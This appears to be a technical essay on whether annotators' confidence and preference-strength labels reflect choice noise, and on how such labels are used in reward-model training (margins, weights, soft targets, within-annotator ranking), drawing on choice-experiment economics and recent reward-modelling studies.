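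An analyst who estimates the noise separately for the two groups will be misled. With a value difference of 1, 96% accuracy on the sure choices implies noise with a standard deviation of 0.58, and 72% accuracy on the unsure choices implies 1.76, so the sure choices look three times as precise. An analyst who used these estimates to predict how often people repeat their choices would get 92% for sure choices and 59% for unsure ones, but the true rates are 81% and 65%.

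The error comes from sorting the choices by a report that itself depends on the noise. Real data have a second problem. People are also more confident about pairs with a larger value difference, and from choices alone we can estimate only the product of that difference and the precision.

### The weight of a judgment and the noise of a person

A developer can still use the 96% and the 72%. Suppose she knows that one of two answers is worth 1 unit more than the other, but not which one. The odds that the annotator picked the better answer are 22 to 1 if the annotator is sure and about 2.5 to 1 if the annotator is unsure.

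When several annotators with the same values and the same noise judge a pair independently, these odds multiply. If one annotator is sure that A is better and three prefer B but are unsure, the odds still favour A, at about 1.4 to 1. A fourth unsure vote for B would make them favour B. So the developer is right to give a sure choice more weight, even if nobody's noise changed.

A kitchen scale works in the same way. If it is accurate to within about 10 grams, a reading that one parcel is 50 grams heavier than another is strong evidence about which is heavier, and a difference of 2 grams is weak evidence. The noise, which is how much the reading would vary if someone weighed the same parcels again, is the same in both cases. Confidence can reasonably determine how much weight to give a single judgment as evidence, as the size of the difference does here.

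### When noise really changes

An annotator's noise may rise when she is tired, when the topic is unfamiliar, or when she skims. Whether her confidence also falls depends on whether she notices. Suppose the standard deviation of her noise, σ, doubles from 1 to 2. If she doesn't notice, she will still say "sure" whenever x is more than 1 away from zero. If she does notice, she should say it only when x is more than 4 away from zero, because the log-odds that her choice is right are 2|x|/σ², and doubling σ means x must be four times as far from zero to give the same log-odds.

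| | Says "sure" | Right when sure | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original noise | 52% | 96% | 84% |
| Doubled noise, not noticed | 66% | 76% | 69% |
| Doubled noise, fully noticed | 7% | 91% | 69% |

The same loss of precision can make a person report more confidence or much less. Brus and colleagues' food experiment suggests that people may notice some kinds of noise and miss others.

Higher confidence may sometimes indicate a less noisy choice, but confidence can also change on its own. In a survey about protecting the spotted owl, people's familiarity with the bird was related to how certain they were of what they would pay (reported in Hensher, Rose and Beck, 2012, *Are there specific design elements of choice experiments and types of people*). If familiarity also makes answers less noisy, their certainty carried some information about noise. Roy Brouwer and colleagues (2010) asked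 people to rate their certainty from 0 to 10 after each of a series of choices. The ratings suggested that people felt they were learning as they went along, but the choices showed no statistical evidence of learning or fatigue (reported in Beck, Fifer and Rose, 2016, *Can you ever be certain?*).

### A test with repeated pairs

If an annotator sees the same pairs again and repeats her sure choices more often, that doesn't show that those choices were less noisy, even at equal value difference. In the constant-noise example, the value difference was always 1, and repetition still differed by 16 points between sure and unsure choices.

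A better test measures confidence on some choices and consistency on others. Suppose an annotator judges the same set of pairs in several sessions, some when she is fresh and some late at night. In each session, the researcher measures her confidence on the odd-numbered pairs and counts how often her choices on the even-numbered pairs match the ones she makes most often in the other sessions. The even-numbered pairs are the same each time, so their value differences are too, unless her tastes have changed. Because confidence and consistency are measured on different pairs, a lucky draw can't raise both.

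If all the pairs resemble the one in the example and the noise is constant, she will make her usual choice about 84% of the time in every session, however confident she feels. If her noise doubles when she is tired, this falls to 69%. The researcher can then see whether her confidence fell in the same sessions. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop of that size, the researcher needs about 120 judgments in each state, and more if her usual choice is uncertain. Unfamiliar topics are harder to test, because learning about a topic may change her values as well as her noise.

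Economists have carried out parts of this design. *Preference Uncertainty, Preference Refinement and Paired Comparison Choice Experiments* (Kingsley, 2006) uses paired comparisons to measure each person's consistency and to retest choices that conflicted with the rest. *A within-sample investigation of test–retest reliability in choice experiment surveys* (Mørkbak and Olsen) reports an experiment in which people faced identical choices twice, with real money at stake, and tests separately for changes in preferences and in error variance. Spicer and Sanborn tested whether people contradict themselves in risky choices because the questions come in a different order the second time. Order made no difference to consistency in two experiments, which suggests that the inconsistency comes from noise within the person.

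### Stated certainty in choice experiments

Economists have entered confidence directly into the noise term in discrete choice experiments. These are surveys in which people choose between hypothetical options, such as screening programmes that differ in mortality risk, travel time and cost. Researchers use the choices to estimate what people would pay for each attribute. Many also ask after each choice how certain the person is, and let precision depend on the answer, for example:

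β = exp(τ × certainty)

If τ is 0.1, a choice with a certainty rating of 8 out of 10 has 1.65 times the precision of a choice rated 3. If τ is zero, precision doesn't depend on the certainty rating.

Lundhede, Olsen and colleagues (2009), in *Handling respondent uncertainty in choice experiments*, examined this question using two surveys about the environment. The unexplained variation in people's choices fell as their stated certainty rose, but accounting for certainty only slightly improved the model's overall ability to predict choices. Recoding uncertain answers as different choices generally had no significant effect on estimated willingness to pay, and tended to make the estimates less precise.

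Beck, Rose and Hensher (2013), in *Consistently inconsistent*, found that certainty also explained part of the noise in choices between cars. A 2011 working-paper version reports that less certain choices were noisier, and that the estimates changed substantially with the method used to include certainty. The published paper advises caution because there is no theory of how certainty should enter the model, and a better statistical fit may have nothing to do with how people behave.

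The constant-noise example supports that caution because it would also produce a positive τ. So would differences between pairs that the model fails to capture. *Tough and easy choices* (Olsen, Lundhede and colleagues, 2011) found that people are more certain when the chosen option is worth much more to them than the next best one, and Brouwer and colleagues found the same. If a model underestimates the value difference for some pairs, people will be both surer and more consistent on those pairs than it predicts, and fitting the model will wrongly attribute the extra consistency to lower noise.

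Dekker, Hess and Brouwer (2016), in *Decision uncertainty in multi-attribute stated preference studies*, try to avoid the problem by treating uncertainty as a hidden variable that affects both the choice and the certainty rating. They estimate it partly from the person's characteristics and from how evenly matched the options are, which they judge from a separate group of respondents. In a Dutch survey about flood risk, uncertain people chose more randomly and more often chose to change nothing. Allowing for both effects raised the estimate of what people would pay. A simpler model that used the ratings directly gave similar estimates.

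This method deals with errors in the ratings, but it would probably still give the wrong answer in the constant-noise example. The annotator is right more often when she is sure, and the model can fit that pattern only by assigning those choices lower hidden uncertainty and higher precision.

People also tend to pick the option of changing nothing. This tendency shifts choices systematically towards one option, so lowering β for uncertain choices doesn't correct it.

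Dave, Toner and Chen (2023), in *Accounting for respondent's preference uncertainty in choice experiments*, separate two sources of uncertainty in a Lisbon survey about flats with different levels of traffic noise. One is the set of options on offer, and the other is the respondent's indecision, together with chance. Only the second resembles choice noise, but a single certainty rating mixes the two.

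Analysts can use response time, which people don't report themselves, as a substitute for stated certainty. Uggeldahl, Jacobsen and colleagues (2016), in *Choice certainty in Discrete Choice Experiments*, found that it was a better substitute than eye movements and improved the choice model more. But people also decide faster when the difference they perceive happens to be large, so sorting choices by speed can mislead an analyst in the same way as sorting them by confidence.

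### Where the survey results conflict

*The joint estimation of respondent-reported certainty and acceptability with choice* models the choice and the certainty rating together. It finds surprisingly little difference between certain and uncertain choices in how strongly people respond to each attribute. In a logistic model, each response is the product of precision and taste, so if certain choices had much higher precision, all the responses should have been stronger for them.

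Another conflict concerns people who are always certain. Regier, Sicsic and Watson (2019), in *Choice certainty and deliberative thinking in discrete choice experiments*, argue that a thoughtful person should be sure about easy choices and unsure about hard ones, so someone who reports 10 out of 10 every time may not be thinking much. They tested this with 812 women in France choosing between breast cancer screening programmes and 1,200 Canadians choosing which incidental findings from a genetic test they would want to know. People whose certainty was high on average but varied from choice to choice took longer, relied less on shortcuts and chose more consistently. They were also more likely to pass a check on whether they preferred an option that was better in some respects and worse in none.

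Regier and colleagues also cite a 2014 study by Regier and others in which uncertain people revealed more precise information about their preferences. Yet in the three studies they review that entered certainty into the error term, more certain choices were less noisy. Both findings can be true, because the relationship between certainty and noise within a person can be the opposite of the relationship between people. A careful annotator may be more consistent on the pairs she rates 9 for certainty than on those she rates 5, while a careless colleague rates everything 10. A model with one τ for everybody mixes these two kinds of comparison.

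The wording of the question may matter too. Many of these surveys ask how certain people are that they would make the same choice in real life. Someone can be sure she prefers the electric car but still doubt that she would pay for it.

Beck, Fifer and Rose could check such answers against behaviour. They recruited 148 Sydney motorists for a ten-week GPS tracking study. In the last five weeks, the drivers could earn money by driving less, speeding less and avoiding driving at night. About half had said beforehand what they would do. According to Regier and colleagues, counting every promised change with a certainty below 9 out of 10 as no change widened the gap between what people said and what they did, and weighting choices by certainty had no effect on it. Modelling choices and certainty together narrowed the gap. Beck and colleagues also tried making precision depend on certainty, as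 Lundhede and colleagues had done, but that model was harder to estimate and fitted less well.

### Cognitive uncertainty

Experiments in which people state an amount instead of choosing between two options provide better evidence that doubt can reflect noise. People may reverse a choice because the two options are close in value, but the difference between two prices they give for the same item measures in dollars how much their answers vary.

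In *Cognitive Uncertainty*, Enke and Graeber (2023) asked 500 people how much lotteries, such as a 25% chance of winning $20, were worth to them. After each answer, participants gave the percentage chance that their true valuation lay within 50 cents of their stated amount. Cognitive uncertainty is 100% minus this figure. Another 500 people estimated probabilities from samples of coloured balls and rated how likely they were to be within 1 percentage point of the best possible answer.

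Some problems came up twice, and people who were more uncertain gave answers that differed more. The rank correlation was 0.27 for lotteries and 0.30 for probabilities. These correlations are low partly because a single gap between two answers is a poor measure of how variable someone is. If the true spread of answers varied across decisions with a standard deviation of half its average, even a perfect measure of that spread would correlate with the gap at only about 0.5.

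The correlation doesn't show that a given person can tell when their own choices have become noisier. Some of it may come from the problems, because people were less uncertain about lotteries with a very high or very low chance of winning, where valuations also have less room to vary. Some of it reflects differences between people, which account for just over half of the variation in cognitive uncertainty. Women, for instance, reported 5 to 11 percentage points more cognitive uncertainty than men.

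An experiment by Enke and Graeber is more informative on this point. They made some problems harder by writing the probabilities as arithmetic expressions, so that "10%" became "(7×6/2 − 11)%". The lotteries were unchanged, but people became more uncertain and their answers responded less to the probabilities, as would happen if working out the problem had become noisier. So people do seem to notice at least this kind of difficulty, which is easy to see, but an annotator who skims an answer has no such visible sign that their judgment is less reliable.

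Cognitive uncertainty also predicted bias. The next table applies the study's estimates to a lottery with a $20 prize.

| Chance of winning | Average payout | Valuation with no uncertainty | Valuation with 50% uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $2 | $5.40 | $7.20 |
| 90% | $18 | $17.10 | $13.60 |

Uncertain people valued the poor lottery more and the good one less. Enke and Graeber explain this with a model in which people combine a noisy impression of the right answer with a middling default:

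answer = λ × impression + (1 − λ) × default

The noisier the impression, the smaller λ should be. They note that people who sometimes answer at random would produce much the same averages, and leave open whether the noise itself changes people's answers or people answer differently because they know they might be wrong.

In this model, the consistency of a person's answers is a poor guide to how noisy her impressions are. Suppose the right answers vary around the default with a standard deviation of $2. If one person's impressions have noise of $1, her best λ is 0.8, and her repeated answers vary with a standard deviation of 80 cents. If another person's impressions have noise of $4, her best λ is 0.2, and her repeated answers also vary by 80 cents. A researcher who looked only at repeated answers would think the two people equally precise. The researcher could tell them apart by their confidence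 reports, because the first person should think it about 42% likely that she is within 50 cents of the right answer, and the second only 22%.

Higher confidence indicates a less noisy choice only if people judge their own noise correctly and the right answers are equally spread out in the cases being compared. As Beckmann, Brunne and Heinrich (2026) point out, uncertainty in this model comes from the person's prior expectations as well as from noise in her deliberation. Someone who finds a wide range of answers plausible beforehand will be less certain afterwards, even with the same noise.

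Later work extends the idea to other decisions. Enke and Graeber, in *Cognitive Uncertainty in Intertemporal Choice*, find that uncertain people treat short and long delays as more alike than they are, which can make them look very impatient. Lucia (2023), in *What Drives Violations of the Independence Axiom?*, tested the axiom, a rule of standard economic theory that a preference between two lotteries should stay the same when both are mixed in the same way with a third. Fast choices made with high confidence followed the rule more often. This fits the view that doubt accompanies noisy thinking. But constant noise would produce the same result among people whose real preferences obey the rule, because their confident choices reflect those preferences more often.

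If annotators also fall back on a default when they are unsure, many of their strength labels will be "slightly better", even for pairs that differ a great deal, and they may well give the same labels the next day. A developer who measured annotators' noise by how often they repeat a label would then rate the least certain annotators among the most precise.

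## Do strength and confidence labels improve a reward model?

A developer can test whether strength and confidence labels improve a reward model without knowing why confident choices are more reliable. She can add the labels to training and check whether the model ranks new answers more accurately. Results so far are mixed, and they depend on how the labels are used in training and what they contain.

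### Five ways to use a label

Let Δr be the reward model's score for the answer the annotator chose minus its score for the one she rejected. Ordinary Bradley–Terry training minimises the average of −log σ(Δr), so it favours large positive values of Δr. In the table, m is the strength label (1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better"), and p is the annotator's stated probability that her choice is right.

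| Use of the label | Loss | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | −log σ(Δr − m) | Each step on the scale is worth a fixed amount of value |
| Weight | −m log σ(Δr) | One "much better" counts as much as three "slightly better" |
| Soft target | −p log σ(Δr) − (1 − p) log σ(−Δr) | The stated probability is calibrated |
| Precision | −log σ(β(m)Δr) | The label shows how noisy the choice was |
| Ranking | Depends on the order of the labels | A person's stronger labels go with her larger value differences |

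Meta introduced the margin for Llama 2, and Wang and colleagues introduced the weight for HelpSteer2-Preference. Suppose the model scores the chosen answer 1 point higher than the rejected one. With a label of 3, the margin loss is −log σ(1 − 3) = 2.13, and the weighted loss is 3 × 0.313 = 0.94. The last two columns show how fast each loss falls as the gap widens, which determines how hard training pushes the scores apart.

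| Loss at Δr = 1 | m = 1 | m = 3 | Push, m = 1 | Push, m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Margin | 0.69 | 2.13 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Weight | 0.31 | 0.94 | 0.27 | 0.81 |

When the model's prediction is already correct, the margin loss and the weighted loss both widen the gap between the two answers' scores, and about equally strongly. The high margin loss of 2.13 therefore doesn't drive the model away from the correct prediction, which Wang and colleagues worry it could. The two losses differ much more when the model is badly wrong. If it scores the rejected answer 3 points higher and the label is "much better", the gradient has a size of 2.86 for the weighted loss and 1.00 for the margin loss, which is the margin loss's maximum.

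Margins and weights also lead to different final scores. If annotators pick A over B 80% of the time, plain training settles on a score gap of 1.39. Adding a margin of 1 to every choice raises the gap to 2.15, and a margin of 3 raises it to 4.10. Weighting every choice equally leaves the gap at 1.39, but unequal weights give stronger preferences more influence. If seven people find A slightly better, three find B much better, and "much better" counts three times as much, B wins by nine votes to seven.

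A reward model trained on people's stated confidence as a soft target learns any overconfidence in it. If people who say 90% are right only 75% of the time, as is typical on general-knowledge questions, training towards 90% produces a reward gap of 2.20, twice the 1.10 that corresponds to 75%.

Treating the label as precision has the opposite effect to adding a margin. Suppose annotators pick A 80% of the time and call it "much better". Without the label, the 80% implies a reward gap of 1.39. A margin makes the gap larger, but if "much better" means three times the usual precision, the gap is only 0.46. A developer therefore has to decide what the label means before using it.

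*Labels have Human Values* (2026) describes a reward model in which precision varies between groups of people with different values rather than between confidence levels. For each group, the model divides the difference in reward by a learned "temperature", the inverse of precision. Because the rewards also depend on the group, the data may not be enough to separate them from the temperature, just as choices alone aren't enough to separate β from Δu.

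### The HelpSteer2-Preference comparison

Wang and colleagues trained reward models with the plain, margin and weighted losses on the same 6,766 comparisons. They started either from a general language model (Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters) or from a version of it already trained to predict helpfulness ratings. The scores are for RewardBench, a benchmark that measures how often a reward model rates the better of two answers higher.

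| Loss | From the general model | From the helpfulness model |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Weight | 92.7 | 93.7 |

Weighting added 1.2 points in the first case and 1.0 in the second, while the margin added nothing in one case and 0.3 in the other. The helpfulness model scored 93.0 before training on any comparisons. Plain training lowered that score slightly, and only training with weighting raised it.

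These differences are small for what appear to be single training runs. Wang and colleagues tried three learning rates and up to four saved versions of each model, and reported the version with the highest RewardBench score. They did this for every loss, but picking the best of several scores still makes small differences harder to trust. When Kaufmann and colleagues trained a smaller reward model 30 times with the plain loss, its RewardBench scores had a standard deviation of 2.3 points. The 70-billion-parameter models were probably more stable, but one run of each isn't enough to tell.

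The category scores vary more than the total score. When training started from the general model, the margin raised the safety score from 90.5 to 94.6 and lowered the reasoning score from 97.9 to 94.8. The training data contained no unsafe prompts or answers, so the four-point safety gain is unlikely to come from better information about how strongly people preferred safe answers.

In this dataset, m is the rounded average of the three most similar labels rather than one person's report, so a 3 requires at least two annotators to say "much better" and the third to say at least "better". Part of any benefit may therefore come from agreement between people. Filtering out disagreement helped about as much as weighting did. When Wang and colleagues put back the pairs with widely spread labels, the best weighted model's score fell from 93.7 to 92.7, and when they also averaged all the annotators'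 labels instead of the closest three, it fell to 92.3.

The advantage nearly disappeared when they used the three losses to train a chatbot directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. On Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult requests, the chatbots scored 52.8 with the plain loss, 52.6 with the margin and 52.9 with the weight, each plus or minus nearly 3 points.

The comparison dates from October 2024, and its benchmark, RewardBench, has since become less useful. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), Wang and colleagues call it "no longer relevant" for the strongest reward models, because the best ones exceed 95%. They also found that the test contains clues to the right answers, such as formatting differences between correct and incorrect answers in the maths questions. They still kept the weighted loss for the new data, citing the earlier results.

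### Ranking within each annotator

Margins and weights treat one person's "much better" as equal to another's. ResponseRank (Kaufmann and colleagues, December 2025) avoids this by comparing each annotator's labels only with her own other labels. If she calls her preference clear on one pair and slight on another, the model should give the first pair a wider reward gap, by any amount.

For two comparisons with gaps s₁ and s₂, where the first has the stronger label, the model maximises

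P = e^s₁ / (e^s₁ + e^s₂ + 1) × e^s₂ / (e^s₂ + 1)

The 1 stands for an imaginary comparison with a gap of zero, which always comes last, so the formula also rewards the model for agreeing with both choices. If s₁ = 2 and s₂ = 1, P is 0.49. If the gaps are swapped, P falls to 0.22, although the model still agrees with both choices. The plain loss is the same in both cases. For a comparison with no partner, the formula reduces to ordinary Bradley–Terry training.

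Like standardising each person's ratings, this removes differences in how people use the scale, but it also removes real differences in their precision.

Kaufmann and colleagues tested the method on the clear and slight preferences in MultiPref. To imitate ordinary data collection, they drew one of the four annotators' choices at random for each training pair. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model 30 times, each with its own random seed and split of the data, and tested it on RewardBench 2, a newer and harder benchmark.

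| Signal used for ranking | RewardBench 2 | Difference from plain |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain Bradley–Terry) | 52.6 | |
| Stated strength | 53.2 | +0.6 |
| Agreement among four annotators | 55.6 | +3.0 |
| Response time | 47.2 | −5.4 |
| Random order | 47.7 | −4.9 |

Stated strength did not reliably improve the reward model (p = 0.414). The 95% interval runs from roughly −0.9 to +2.1 points, so a useful gain remains possible. Kaufmann and colleagues attribute the result to noise in self-reported strength and to the label having only two levels, which means a comparison can be ranked only against one with the other label. Annotators chose "slight" more often than "clear", which left 33% of the comparisons unpaired.

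The labels contained some information, since ranking by stated strength scored 5.5 points higher than ranking at random. Part of that difference may be because the random version ranked almost every comparison, including the one-third that the strength-based version left unranked.

A plain reward model already learns something about preference strength from the choices, which also limits how much strength labels can add. It scores every answer with a single function, so many choices together constrain the sizes of the gaps between scores. In a simulation by Kaufmann and colleagues, where the true values were known, the correlation between true and predicted gap sizes was 0.53 with plain training and 0.68 with ResponseRank, which also used simulated response times.

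### What agreement costs

The agreement signal is partly calculated from strength labels. A clear preference counts as 1 and a slight one as 0.5, and votes for the rejected answer are subtracted. If three annotators clearly prefer A and one slightly prefers B, the score is (3 − 0.5) / 4 = 0.625. Changing the weight of slight preferences to 0.25 or 0.75 made little difference. Kaufmann and colleagues do not report a weight of 1, which would ignore strength, so it is unclear how much the strength labels contributed to the 3-point gain. Averaging the labels over four people may have made them much more useful than one person's label.

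Agreement is expensive to collect because several people must judge every pair. Training with agreement let the model match plain training with about 30% fewer pairs, but at four labels per pair instead of one, that still takes 2.8 times as many labels. A developer who pays per label would do better with plain training unless prompts and answers are scarce or she already collects several labels per pair. She could collect agreement for only some pairs, but the gain on RewardBench 2 disappeared when about 75% of the ranking information was missing, which limits the savings.

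The same scores helped much less when used as soft targets. Kaufmann and colleagues turned each agreement score into a target probability of 0.5 plus half the score, and gained 0.5 points over plain training (p = 0.314). A version based on the average opinion lost 0.4 points (p = 0.694).

One possible reason is that the conversion treats strength of preference as probability. If all four annotators slightly prefer A, their score is 0.5 and the target is 75%, although all four chose A. The target then limits the gap to 1.10. With a ranking, the same score means only that this pair should have a smaller gap than one with four clear preferences.

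### Response time as a rival signal

Response time takes no extra effort to collect, and people usually decide faster when one option is much better. In simulations, ResponseRank used response times to match plain training with 61 to 83% of the data. But those response times came from formulas that tied them to the difference in value between the options, so they were informative by design.

On MultiPref, ranking by response time did no better than ranking at random. Kaufmann and colleagues suspect that the annotation form caused this, because the recorded time includes answering further questions and writing justifications. It also includes reading. Within annotators, response time typically had a correlation of 0.47 with text length but only −0.08 with agreement. The correlation with agreement weakened to −0.05 among texts of similar length. A form that records the choice as soon as the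 annotator makes it might give better results, although the recorded time would still include reading.

Even clean response times would not directly reveal choice noise. In the drift–diffusion model, the leading account of fast decisions, evidence for one option builds up until it reaches a threshold. Its average speed is β(u(A) − u(B)), the same product that determines the choice. An annotator can therefore be fast because u(A) − u(B) is large, because she is precise (high β), or because she sets a low threshold, which makes her more error-prone.

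### Sliders in robotics

Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021) tried a finer scale in robotics. In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, they had people compare two robot movements by placing a slider anywhere between a strong preference for one and a strong preference for the other. A choice shows only which movement has the higher reward. Without noise, a slider position between the ends also shows how large the difference in reward is, relative to that person's scale.

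In their model, people move the slider in proportion to the difference in reward, up to a personal saturation point beyond which they always use the end of the scale. Normally distributed error then shifts the slider. Someone with a low saturation point often gives extreme answers. The robot estimates this point along with the person's preferences, which allows for some of the differences in scale use that fixed margins ignore.

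In a simulated driving task with 284 runs, the learned preferences matched the true ones better with a slider than with three options (A, B or about equal). After 20 questions, their similarity was 0.86 with the slider and 0.77 with the three options, where 1 is a perfect match. The users were simulated and followed the assumed model exactly, with little noise (a standard deviation of 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1).

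Real people were noisier, so Wilde and colleagues assumed a standard deviation of 0.35, based on pilot trials. With that much noise, someone whose true position is 0.35 in favour of one movement will place the slider on the other side about 13% of the time, allowing for rounding. They note that such a high estimate may mean their model of people is inaccurate.

They then asked 18 people in one study and 14 in another to teach a robot how to serve a drink. Models trained on slider answers predicted further answers significantly better. But the main test used only slider answers, which may favour a model that has already learned how a person uses the slider. When participants rated the movement the robot had learned, the slider gave no significant improvement, and they found it slightly harder to use than the three options.

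Kaufmann and colleagues also tested their method on simulated control tasks, using the true difference in reward as the strength signal. Even with this perfect signal, the reward model's accuracy rose by three percentage points in one of four tasks and changed by less than half a point in the others. Plain training already gave over 99% accuracy in two of the tasks, which left little room for improvement.

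### What recent projects do with confidence

Some recent projects collect confidence ratings but don't train on them. *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (2026) asks researchers to choose between two options and state their confidence from 0 to 1. A confidence of 0.8 gives the comparison a weight of 2 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.6, and 0.5 gives it no weight. These weights affect only the evaluation, and the models of individual researchers learn from the choices alone.

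*WorldJen* (2026) reports 2,696 votes by seven people on AI-generated videos. The annotators used the three confidence labels very differently, and the ranking counts every vote equally. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* uses strength labels to select its test pairs.

Other 2026 methods infer reliability from the choices instead of asking annotators about it. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates the true preference for each pair and how often each annotator reports it correctly, using each estimate to refine the other. An annotator who correctly labels 90% of the pairs where A is better, 80% of those where B is better and 40% of the ties gets a reliability score of 0.70.

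*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives each comparison a weight w between 0 and 1, the probability that the label records the true preference rather than its opposite. Suppose the model assigns a 20% probability to the reported choice being the truly preferred one. With w = 1, the label has a likelihood of 20%. With w = 0.5, the likelihood is 50% whatever probability the model assigns, so the label has no influence. If the weights were unconstrained, any label could be dismissed as an error, so the method has to assume that most comparisons are reliable and penalise low weights.

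Neither method needs confidence reports, but both can mistake an unusual taste for an error. An annotator who consistently prefers short answers may look unreliable if the other annotators prefer long ones. Ghafouri and colleagues propose measuring each annotator's consistency directly, for example over time and across different wordings of a question, and multiplying her part of the loss by the result. An annotator with a stable minority taste would then keep her full weight.

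### Why a better score does not measure noise

Strength labels can improve a reward model even if annotators make no random errors, because the labels show how much more an annotator values one option than another. If a perfectly consistent annotator strongly prefers A to C and only slightly prefers A to B, the model can infer that she prefers B to C, although she never compared them.

A score can also rise because the new loss changes how training behaves. On held-out MultiPref pairs, ranking comparisons at random raised accuracy from 70.9% to 72.2%, although the order contained no information. Ranking them by stated strength raised it to 73.9%, but plain training reached 74.2% when Kaufmann and colleagues stopped after two passes through the data instead of three. They think the ranking loss prevents some of the overfitting in the third pass.

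A benchmark that counts correct rankings doesn't measure the size of the gaps between rewards. If every reward doubled, the benchmark score would stay the same, but a choice with a predicted probability of 80% would now have one of 94%. To learn how noisy people's choices are, a developer has to compare these predicted probabilities with how often people make the same choice again.
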